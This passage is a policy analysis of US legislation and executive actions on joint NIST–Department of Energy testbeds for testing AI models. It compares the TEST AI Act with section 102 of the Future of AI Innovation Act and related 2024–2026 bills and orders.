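The plan recommends investing, through DOE and the National Science Foundation, in testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, real-world settings, including farming, transport and health care. The aim is partly to help new systems reach the market. A hospital might use such a testbed to see whether a prototype that schedules operations works during a real week of emergencies. Its staff would learn a lot about the prototype, but they might not produce the kind of result the TEST AI Act's sponsors want, such as a method that a second hospital could use to compare rival products.

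A recommendation in the plan doesn't bind an agency in the way a statute does, and the plan has no money of its own.

### In 2026, much of the new testing went elsewhere

NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation platform in July 2026. Kelley presents it as NIST's own project for grading models. The White House made larger changes that summer, which gave the most sensitive work to other agencies.

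President Trump's June order on hacking tests, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. It required them to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. The order doesn't name the Department of Energy, though it allows for coordination with other agencies.

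NIST's place in the order was not secure either. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft left the Secretary of Commerce out of the consultation. It also would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

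Officials finished the resulting framework in August, within the order's 60-day deadline. They still had not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Three days after signing the order on hacking, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The published text does not repeat the instruction that DOE test frontier models for nuclear risk or the requirement for yearly reports to the President. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so similar instructions may be classified.

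The new memorandum mainly covers AI that military and intelligence agencies use. It calls for a plan for an "AI test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money, and DOE has a part in the planning. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI by early October. The President did not address the memorandum to Commerce, but other agencies could still ask NIST for help.

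NIST had described the TRAINS taskforce as a way of carrying out Biden's memorandum, which has since been rescinded. NIST doesn't appear to have said what the rescission meant for the taskforce, and its note about continued growth dates from a month before it.

| Arrangement | NIST's part | DOE's part | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Leads on testing environments | Partner | Revoked, January 2025 |
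| Commerce–Energy memorandum, August 2024 | Leads most unclassified tests, negotiates access to models | Leads nuclear tests | Runs to August 2029 unless a party leaves |
| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Leads unclassified tests | Leads nuclear tests | Rescinded, June 2026 |
| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | Chair | Member, with ten laboratories | More than ten agencies, May 2026 |
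| Hacking tests, June 2026 | Gives advice | Not named | Framework finished in August, unpublished on 10 September |
| Genesis Mission memorandum, August 2026 | Partner | Partner | Signed, but not about testing models |

### Testing AI is not the same as using it for science

In August 2026, NIST signed an agreement with DOE's Office of Science to join the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy (2026) calls a "national AI-for-science effort". The agreement covers biotechnology, quantum science and the design of materials, among other fields. It concerns using AI for science, so it should not be counted as another step towards joint testbeds for evaluating AI.

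The difference is in what the researchers are trying to learn. A chemist who asks a model to propose a better battery material judges the model by whether the battery works. A tester gives the same model hundreds of chemistry problems with known answers to learn how often it is wrong and whether it would help somebody make a poison.

NIST's two projects for the mission fall on the chemist's side of this divide. NIST will run both over two years with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. One will develop AI agents for manufacturing, starting with a project that aims to increase drone production capacity tenfold. The other will build agents that detect and fix cyberattacks on power grids, water plants and similar systems.

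The two activities do overlap. An AI agent needs thorough testing before it repairs the controls of a water plant, and other agencies might be able to use the methods developed for that testing. The Genesis Mission also gives DOE another route to commercial models. Its partners have promised more than $800 million in support, including access to models and computing. But a company that gives materials scientists access to a model may not have agreed to let testers remove the model's safeguards.

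The mission could even make joint testing harder, because scientists working on it will want time on the same supercomputers, and DOE has promised NIST only its best effort.

### Would a statute make the work last?

One argument for a statute is that executive directives are easily cancelled. Since January 2025, the president has revoked the executive order that called for NIST–DOE testbeds and rescinded the memorandum that assigned DOE the job of testing AI for nuclear risks. Either agency can leave the 2024 agreement with 30 days' notice. A laboratory director deciding whether to hire five specialists for several years might reasonably want a firmer commitment.

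The testing has been steadier than the paperwork, though. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on testing, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By May 2026, Google and Microsoft had also agreed to give the government access to models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. TRAINS grew under Trump, who had scrapped the order behind much of Biden's AI policy. Both administrations evidently thought that testing advanced models was worthwhile.

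That is somewhat reassuring, but it shows only that the work survives when the people in charge want it. A new administration is most likely to drop the parts it cares less about. For example, Biden's memorandum had NIST's institute consider weapons risks as well as risks to privacy and civil rights, but Trump's order on hacking contains no similar requirement.

More importantly, the Act's 2025 text would protect little of what the agencies were doing. It doesn't mention TRAINS, testing for nuclear risk or testing models before release. If Congress had passed it in May 2025, Trump could still have rescinded the October 2024 memorandum a year later, and DOE would still have lost its published instruction to test for nuclear risk.

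The 2023 text, with its classified testbed and yearly assessments of misuse, would have come closer to codifying the agencies' joint work. But the agencies had not yet signed their agreement, so it was hard to describe the bill as codifying anything. By 2025 they had signed it, which made the sponsors' claim about the agencies more accurate, but the bill had moved away from what the agencies were doing.

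The 2025 pilot would instead add work that the executive arrangements mostly leave out. NIST and DOE do not test systems such as a benefits office's chatbot in any of their joint efforts. Biden's memorandum left agencies to run their own tests when buying AI, and Trump's plan would give them guidance from NIST. A shared way to measure how often such a chatbot misleads people would be useful, and it is a better reason to pass the bill than codifying the existing arrangements.

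### Access to models and to results

Testers need access to DOE's experts and computers and to companies' AI models. The bill would help somewhat with access to DOE, but companies could still refuse to share their models.

To test the most advanced models, NIST depends more on the companies than on DOE. NIST can often find a substitute for a DOE computer, but if a developer refuses to share an unreleased model, nobody in government can test it until it comes out. A statute could make NIST a more attractive partner by giving developers some confidence that the office would still exist in three years. This effect would probably be small, since developers have kept signing agreements with the office even though its name has changed twice.

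Executive action has done worst at public reporting. Biden's memorandum required yearly reports to the President but not to the public, and none of the documents on TRAINS contains results. Officials had still not published the hacking framework more than a month after finishing it, so a small developer could not read the rules for a process the government was inviting it to join.

A statute can require reports to Congress, and a later president can't cancel that requirement alone. The single report in the 2025 text would cover NIST's pilot, but not how DOE's nuclear tests were going or how the NSA decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Legislators could add one sentence requiring a yearly summary of all federal tests of frontier models, with a classified annex. The summary would cost less than a testbed, and Congress might learn more from it about the existing collaboration.

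### The case for leaving it to the executive

The best argument against codifying this work is that an administration can respond to events within a summer, which Congress usually can't do. The hacking order went from signature to finished framework in about two months. Stanciuc reported in August that the framework was complete, only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The 2025 bill has spent 19 months in committee, and if it passed, the agencies would have up to 180 days just to sign their memorandum.

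Executive orders are also easier to correct than laws. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed outside assessors and wants NIST to publish criteria for the trusted partners who get early access to models under the hacking order. Agencies could adopt both ideas without a new law.

A statute might also assign the work to the wrong agencies. In 2023 NIST and DOE were sensible choices for a bill about AI misuse. By 2026 hacking had become one of the government's most urgent concerns about advanced models, and the NSA led the testing for it. The bill doesn't guarantee the NSA a seat on its working group. The NSA could still advise NIST, but a law that names NIST and DOE as the partners makes the NSA easier to overlook.

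These objections are stronger against detailed rules than against a general duty. Congress could require NIST to test AI systems with DOE's help and leave the choice of tests to the two agencies. The 2025 text does roughly this, since it gives the working group a list of properties to consider and lets NIST try different ways of measuring them.

Speed also matters less for the work the 2025 text describes. A test for a new kind of cyberattack may be useless if it arrives a year late. A standard method for measuring errors in a government chatbot takes longer to develop and becomes more valuable as more users adopt it. Agencies and companies are unlikely to rebuild their testing around a method the next Commerce Secretary might drop.

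## Whether the provisions moved into broader bills

Legislators often put parts of a small bill into a larger one, so the TEST AI Act's provisions could become law even if the Act itself never does. Several broader bills would have NIST and DOE test AI together, but that alone doesn't show that their drafters took anything from the TEST AI Act. Resemblances come in three degrees:

- Copied text: a passage from one bill reappears in another with few changes.
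- A redrafted mechanism: two bills give the same agencies much the same duties and deadlines, in different words.
- A shared idea: two bills agree only on something general, such as having the government test AI.

Matching text is the best evidence that a broader bill drew on the TEST AI Act, although drafters may have copied both passages from a third document. A shared idea is very weak evidence, because by 2024 many people in Washington wanted the government to test AI.

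### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, is the strongest candidate for a much broader bill that took in the TEST AI Act's provisions. Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced it on 18 April 2024 with Todd Young of Indiana, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Marsha Blackburn. It would have written NIST's AI Safety Institute into law, offered prizes for AI research, prepared government datasets for training AI and sought an alliance with friendly countries on standards. Section 102 dealt with testbeds.

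The April version of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) put NIST in charge of the testbeds. The section, which had no end date, would have given NIST 180 days to start a programme in coordination with DOE and the National Science Foundation (NSF). NIST would have given priority to finding situations in which AI systems could create security risks, using classified testbeds at the national laboratories if necessary.

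Cantwell and Young then wrote a substitute for the July markup. The U.S. Senate copy retitles section 102 "Interagency coordination and program to facilitate artificial intelligence testbeds". The section has NIST and DOE lead the programme jointly, gives them a year to start it and ends it seven years after enactment. Luján and Thune's substitute for the TEST AI Act, which the committee took up the same day, has all three features.

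The table compares section 102 with the two early texts of the TEST AI Act, both of which appear in the U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2024).

| | TEST AI Act, 2023 text | Section 102, April 2024 | TEST AI Act, 2024 text | Section 102, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the work | NIST, coordinating with DOE | NIST, coordinating with DOE and the NSF | NIST and DOE jointly | NIST and DOE jointly, coordinating with the NSF |
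| Time allowed to start | No deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Classified testbeds | As necessary | If necessary | As necessary | If necessary |
| Main focus | Federal and commercial AI | No limit to federal AI | AI that agencies use or may use | No limit to federal AI |
| Agreement guaranteeing access to DOE | Required | None | Required | None |
| Who writes the metrics | No metrics | NIST, collaborating with DOE | NIST and DOE jointly | NIST and DOE jointly |
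| Evaluation | None | Once, within three years of the start | Within three years of the start, then yearly | Once, within three years of the start |
| End date | None | None | Seven years after enactment | Seven years after enactment |

By July the two bills had much the same mechanism in different words. What the table can't show is which bill influenced the other.

### Which bill borrowed from which?

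Some provisions probably moved from the broader bill to the TEST AI Act. The metrics and the three-year evaluation were in Cantwell's April bill before they appeared in any known text of the TEST AI Act. The act's 2024 text would have the agencies "evaluate the success" of the pilot "using the metrics developed" under an earlier subsection, and both phrases are in the April bill.

The definition of blue-teaming seems to have moved the same way. The April bill defined it as finding and fixing weaknesses in the "network security posture" of an AI system. Both July substitutes have the same sentence without the word "network", which the April version used twice. The April definition of red-teaming also listed things to look for, such as harmful outputs and risks of misuse, but both July substitutes shortened it to "structured adversarial testing efforts of an artificial intelligence system".

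These definitions are clearly copied, but in the Cantwell–Young substitute they belong to section 101, on the AI Safety Institute, and section 102 uses neither term. They show that the two bills' drafters worked from common material, and are weaker evidence about the testbeds.

However, section 102 may have drawn partly on the TEST AI Act. Its July title looks very much like a combination of two earlier headings, "Interagency coordination to facilitate testbeds" from the main section of the 2023 TEST AI text and "Program on artificial intelligence testbeds" from Cantwell's April bill. The classified testbed also appeared first in the TEST AI Act, six months before Cantwell introduced her bill.

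However, section 102 defines a testbed differently from the TEST AI Act. If the drafters had simply folded the Act into the section, they would probably have brought its definition too. Section 102's definition follows President Biden's 2023 executive order in requiring "transparent" testing and in measuring usability, and adds trustworthiness. The section's list of dangers, ending in "critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards", also closely follows the order. Some of what the bills share may therefore come from the White House.

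Senate staff most likely revised the two bills side by side. Both had to get through the same committee on the same day, and both changed in the same way. The TEST AI Act's drafters replaced misuse with vulnerabilities, and the priority in section 102 changed from risky "scenarios" to "security vulnerabilities". The same lawyer may have drafted both, since the file codes on the Cantwell–Young substitute and the printed S. 3162 both begin with BAG24, which is probably a drafter's initials and the year. Drafting the bills together would explain the matching definitions even if no one had decided to merge them.

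### No sponsor appears to have announced a merger

No known statement from a sponsor settles the question. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* describes the April bill's testbed programme without mentioning the TEST AI Act. When the committee approved the bill in July, Cantwell credited the recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, according to the Senate committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

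The best evidence of a personal link is that Luján sponsored both bills. He was not one of the four senators who introduced S. 4178 in April, but the committee's announcement at the end of July listed him among the bill's leaders. He joined around the time the bill took on features of his own proposal, and he may have asked for them, or he may have joined because he liked testbeds and had laboratories in his state. Blackburn sponsored both bills from the start, so she or her staff could equally have carried ideas between them.

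The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 4178 on its own by voice vote and the TEST AI Act (S. 3162) as part of a block at the same meeting. This is mild evidence against a merger of the two, because if members had thought section 102 of S. 4178 replaced the TEST AI Act, they would have had little reason to approve both, except perhaps to have a fallback.

The claim that the TEST AI Act's provisions moved into section 102 is therefore a fairly weak inference. It is safer to say that the two bills converged in July 2024.

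If Congress had passed both bills, NIST and DOE would have had two joint testbed programmes with different metrics and the same lifespan. Section 102 might have reduced the duplication, because it would let the agencies use a programme that already existed when the bill became law. A TEST AI pilot could therefore have served both purposes if it had started first.

Neither bill reached the Senate floor. According to the U.S. Senate print, Cantwell reported S. 4178 on 18 December 2024. The TEST AI Act had been reported one day earlier. Supporters of S. 4178 had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, resisted, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). More than 45 companies and advocacy groups had urged Congress to pass S. 4178. The TEST AI Act had far less publicity and no known opponents. Including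 a testbed programme in a broader bill can attract more supporters, but the programme also faces objections to everything else in the bill.

### The 2026 version

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026, again with Blackburn and Hickenlooper. Luján was not among the original sponsors. Section 102 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3952, copies the July 2024 version almost word for word. The only new duty is to organise a hackathon, where participants would look for security weaknesses in AI systems. The bill also adds the words "virtual or otherwise" to its definition of a testbed. The 2023 and 2024 texts of the TEST AI Act both mention "virtual and experimental environments", but the idea is too common to prove that the new wording came from them.

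The rest of the bill changed more. Section 101 now covers CAISI, as NIST's office was then called, and lists seventeen functions instead of seven. One new function would have CAISI produce resources to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for themselves. This is the closest the bill comes to the 2025 text of the TEST AI Act, but they share only the idea. S. 3952 has no counterpart to that text's working group or its public strategy for measurement standards.

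*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) attributes provisions of the bill to the outside advisory committee's reports and says the new version reflects President Trump's AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't mention the TEST AI Act either.

Section 102 of S. 3952 still has the joint leadership and classified testbeds of July 2024, but the TEST AI Act's sponsors removed both from their own bill, S. 1633, in 2025. S. 3952 now contains more of the Act's 2024 text than S. 1633 does.

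### Named dangers

Section 102 lists the dangers that testers should prioritize, including AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, weaknesses in the software AI depends on, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIST or DOE could add others.

Section 102 largely avoids an ambiguity in the 2024 TEST AI text, where it is unclear whether a chatbot's extensive knowledge of nerve agents counts as a "vulnerability". Section 102 uses the word too, but its list begins with "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities" and ends with "such other capabilities" as the agencies consider necessary. An official would have difficulty reconciling that wording with a decision to test only for software flaws.

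The agencies would also have to consider whether their tests apply to models that are trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and could help someone create a pandemic. They might therefore consider a university's protein design model even if no federal agency used it. NIST and DOE could still decide not to test such models, since they would only be required to consider doing so.

### A voluntary programme for companies

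Section 102 would have NIST and DOE offer companies the chance to test their foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks, and robots and AI agents built on such models. The testing would not be tied to government purchasing, so a company could bring in a frontier model that no agency used, which the TEST AI Act's 2025 pilot would exclude.

The April 2024 version described this programme in much more detail, listing seven activities. These included measuring accuracy and bias, setting performance criteria for typical uses and, where the agencies thought it appropriate, publishing reports for a general audience. The July substitute removed the list. Testers could still do most of these things, but a company would know less about what it was volunteering for, and the public would have less reason to expect published results.

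The confidentiality rules also have a serious problem. Access to material that a company considers confidential would be "limited to the contributing private sector person and the Institute", meaning NIST. Read literally, this excludes DOE, which would run the programme jointly with NIST.

A developer might lend NIST an unreleased model with its safeguards removed and mark it confidential. If a model counts as "content", NIST could not pass it to weapons scientists at Los Alamos, who are best able to judge its nuclear knowledge. The developer could avoid this by dealing with DOE separately. The drafters probably didn't intend this restriction. Section 101 has nearly the same sentence for NIST's AI office, where it makes sense, and they may have reused it without thinking about the second agency. Adding "and the Department of Energy" would fix the problem.

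### Paying DOE back

The TEST AI Act doesn't specify who would pay for DOE's help. The Cantwell–Young bill does, in section 104, which first appeared in the July 2024 substitute. DOE would provide its computers, testbeds and experts to NIST on a "reimbursable basis", so NIST would have to pay for them.

If the NIST director in the earlier example wanted a month on a DOE supercomputer and five weapons scientists to test an AI assistant's nuclear knowledge, DOE could hardly argue under section 102 that the subject was outside the programme, because nuclear threats are on the list. DOE would also have one less reason to refuse, because NIST would repay the laboratory's costs. But NIST would need the money, and Congress gave its AI office no more than $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Payment also wouldn't make more weapons scientists available that month.

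NIST would also have a weaker claim to the laboratories' help. Under section 102, the agencies "may" use the laboratories' resources, whereas the April version used "shall". The bill also doesn't require a memorandum sufficient to ensure access, as the TEST AI Act would. NIST would pay for the work, but DOE could still refuse to do it.

The bill lets "the Secretary" waive repayment where this would help carry out the Commerce Department's missions. Section 104 doesn't define the term. The only Secretary it names is the Secretary of Commerce, but section 102 uses "Secretary" to mean the Secretary of Energy. If the Secretary of Commerce holds the power, Commerce can excuse itself from repaying DOE. If the Secretary of Energy holds it, DOE has to judge what Commerce's missions require. Under another clause, the testbed provisions can't be read as letting Commerce use DOE's money, which favours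 giving the decision to Energy.

Repayment would also give Congress a figure for what joint testing costs, at least where DOE had not waived payment. Within a year of enactment, NIST would have to report to Congress the total value of its agreements with DOE. No version of the TEST AI Act would require such a figure.

### What section 102 leaves out

Section 102 omits both the memorandum and the TEST AI Act's focus on the government's own AI. A benefits agency's chatbot could still be tested, but work on cyberattacks and pathogens would probably take priority.

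The metrics are weaker too. NIST and DOE would measure how well the programme encouraged partnerships and how it affected the "integration and use" of AI in government and business, then evaluate its success in encouraging that use. This is an odd way to judge testing, because the programme's score would fall if a test persuaded an agency to abandon a dangerous chatbot, even though the test had worked.

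The programme could also favour using AI for science over testing AI. In April 2024, the bill had a separate testbed for discovering new materials, but section 103 of the July substitute and of S. 3952 lets the agencies use the section 102 programme for that purpose instead. In the July announcement, Blackburn described the bill's testbeds, with Oak Ridge as an example, as places for "synthesizing new materials". A programme could fit that description while testing few models, although the list of security priorities would make it hard to stop testing altogether.

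### The House draft that resembles section 102

The clearest descendant of section 102 is in the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026. The draft would put CAISI into law, set rules for frontier developers and block many state AI laws for three years.

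Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft's testbed programme would bring together the national laboratories, other federal laboratories, NIST, the National AI Research Resource pilot "or a successor program" and private companies. The pilot gives researchers access to computing power and data. Section 102 lists the same participants in the same order. The Energy Secretary, the head of NIST and the director of the NSF would coordinate the work, and testers would prioritise finding security vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that the draft would require NIST and DOE to create AI security testbeds.

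A second match between the draft and S. 3952 makes coincidence less likely. FedScoop quotes a summary of the draft in which Congress's auditors would identify laws that "directly affect AI innovation or unduly burden AI infrastructure (including energy)". S. 3952 includes nearly the same study, which would also cover laws on infrastructure and energy that "unduly burden" AI systems. The 2024 version of the bill included a study of regulatory barriers but lacked that phrase. Obernolte and Trahan's staff therefore probably worked from the 2026 Senate bill, and probably took the testbed programme from it too.

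Section 102 has moved into a broader bill, probably as copied text. Its connection with the TEST AI Act is weaker, because it depends on the uncertain link from July 2024. Section 102 has never included the memorandum guaranteeing access to DOE, which is the feature that most clearly belongs to the TEST AI Act.

The draft also ties the testbeds to a much larger argument over whether Congress should override state laws. Its provisions may not stay together. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July 2026 House members introduced a separate bill, drawn from the draft, that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. If legislators continue to divide up the draft, the testbeds will need a sponsor who specifically supports them.

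### Obernolte's bill for CAISI

On 18 June 2026, Obernolte also introduced a narrower bill with four colleagues, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363). It would put NIST's AI testing office into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

The bill shares with the TEST AI Act the general idea that NIST should evaluate AI, but Roll Call's account of the committee meeting mentions no joint testbed programme with DOE. Unlike the TEST AI Act, the bill addresses funding. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The annual amount is at least double what Congress provided for 2026.

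Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the duties in his bill. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the office needed. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also favoured a larger figure and promised to work on it. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the office could hire.

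This debate applies to every version of the joint testbed. If Congress required NIST to build testbeds and pay DOE for help, an office with $10 million might have to choose between hiring testers and renting a supercomputer. Authorizing more money wouldn't guarantee that Congress would appropriate it, but it would at least show appropriators what the Science Committee thought the work was worth.

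### Other bills with a shared idea

Senators Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate's energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024. The bill would mainly have expanded DOE's own AI research, and it would also have had the department evaluate risks from AI. A similar bill, H.R. 9671, was introduced in the House. Under both bills, DOE would have run the programme itself, whereas the TEST AI Act would have it work with NIST. Both bills rest on the belief that DOE's laboratories can contribute something special. The TEST AI Act's sponsors share that belief, but it was common among senators who dealt with the laboratories.

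Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act with Obernolte on 27 April 2026 (U.S. House, *H. R. 8516*, 2026). The contents list of a draft (U.S. House, 2026) includes a DOE programme of AI research and, in a separate title, federal standards for AI. Those headings suggest a shared interest in DOE research and standards, but they are not evidence that Lieu borrowed a joint testbed from the Senate.

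Blackburn has sponsored every version of both the TEST AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which makes her the most consistent link between them. She has also made her own AI proposals, but it is unclear whether any of them would create a NIST–DOE testbed. Even if one did, her sponsorship alone would not show that she had taken it from the TEST AI Act.

### The defence bills

The annual defence bill passes almost every year, so sponsors of smaller bills often try to attach them to it. The fiscal year 2025 bill contains the only clear case of language from the TEST AI Act's reported text becoming law. That language concerned foreign visitors to the national laboratories and originally came from the Senate Intelligence Committee. The defence bill did not include the testbed provisions or the Future of AI Innovation Act.

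It is still unclear whether the defence bills for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 contain anything that matches the TEST AI Act. A defence bill could include an AI testbed without borrowing from Luján's bill, since the armed forces need to test their own systems. A provision would count as a redraft of the Act's mechanism only if it gave NIST and DOE a shared programme. A provision requiring the Defense Department to test AI for military use would at most share the Act's general idea.

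### Cantwell turns to required testing

Cantwell's October 2026 framework would make testing compulsory for the most advanced models, a change from the voluntary programme she wrote in section 102. The framework has no legislative text to compare with the TEST AI Act, so the two are connected only by a shared idea.

Adding a sentence to S. 3952 would not be enough to carry out the framework. Section 102 of that bill rules out any duty to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, and section 101 gives NIST no new enforcement powers. A mandatory system would require changing both sections or giving the power to another agency. The legislation would also have to specify what happens when a company refuses or fails a test.

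Mandatory testing would put much more pressure on the testbeds. Under a voluntary programme, NIST can turn a company away when its testers are busy. If the law made every leading developer submit its models, a shortage of testers could delay releases or force NIST to run superficial tests. Companies would also contest the results more often, because a bad score would have consequences.

The TEST AI Act's 2025 text might therefore help make a later mandate fair, a role its sponsors don't seem to have claimed for it. A company facing a penalty could reasonably object if two laboratories measured the same model and got different results, and the standards NIST would develop by testing government chatbots might make such conflicts less likely. Those standards would not be enough for Cantwell's purpose, since a method for measuring errors in a benefits chatbot is of little use in testing whether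 a frontier model can help build a weapon.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

No broader bill containing a joint NIST–DOE testbed programme was known to have become law by early December 2026. The table gives the latest known step for each proposal.

| Proposal | Closest resemblance to the TEST AI Act | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | Redrafted mechanism, with some copied definitions | Reported December 2024, lapsed January 2025 |
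| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 | Redrafted mechanism, with the same definitions | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, February 2026 |
| Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 and H.R. 9671 | Shared idea | Lapsed January 2025 |
| American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516 | Shared idea at most | Referred to House committees, April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Redrafted mechanism, probably through section 102 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
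| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Shared idea | Approved by the House Science Committee, June 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | Shared idea | Published without legislative text, October 2026 |

H.R. 9363 had advanced furthest of the proposals still pending. The bill tracker in the American Institute of Physics's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's approval on 25 June as the bill's last action. Like S. 3952 and H.R. 8516, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
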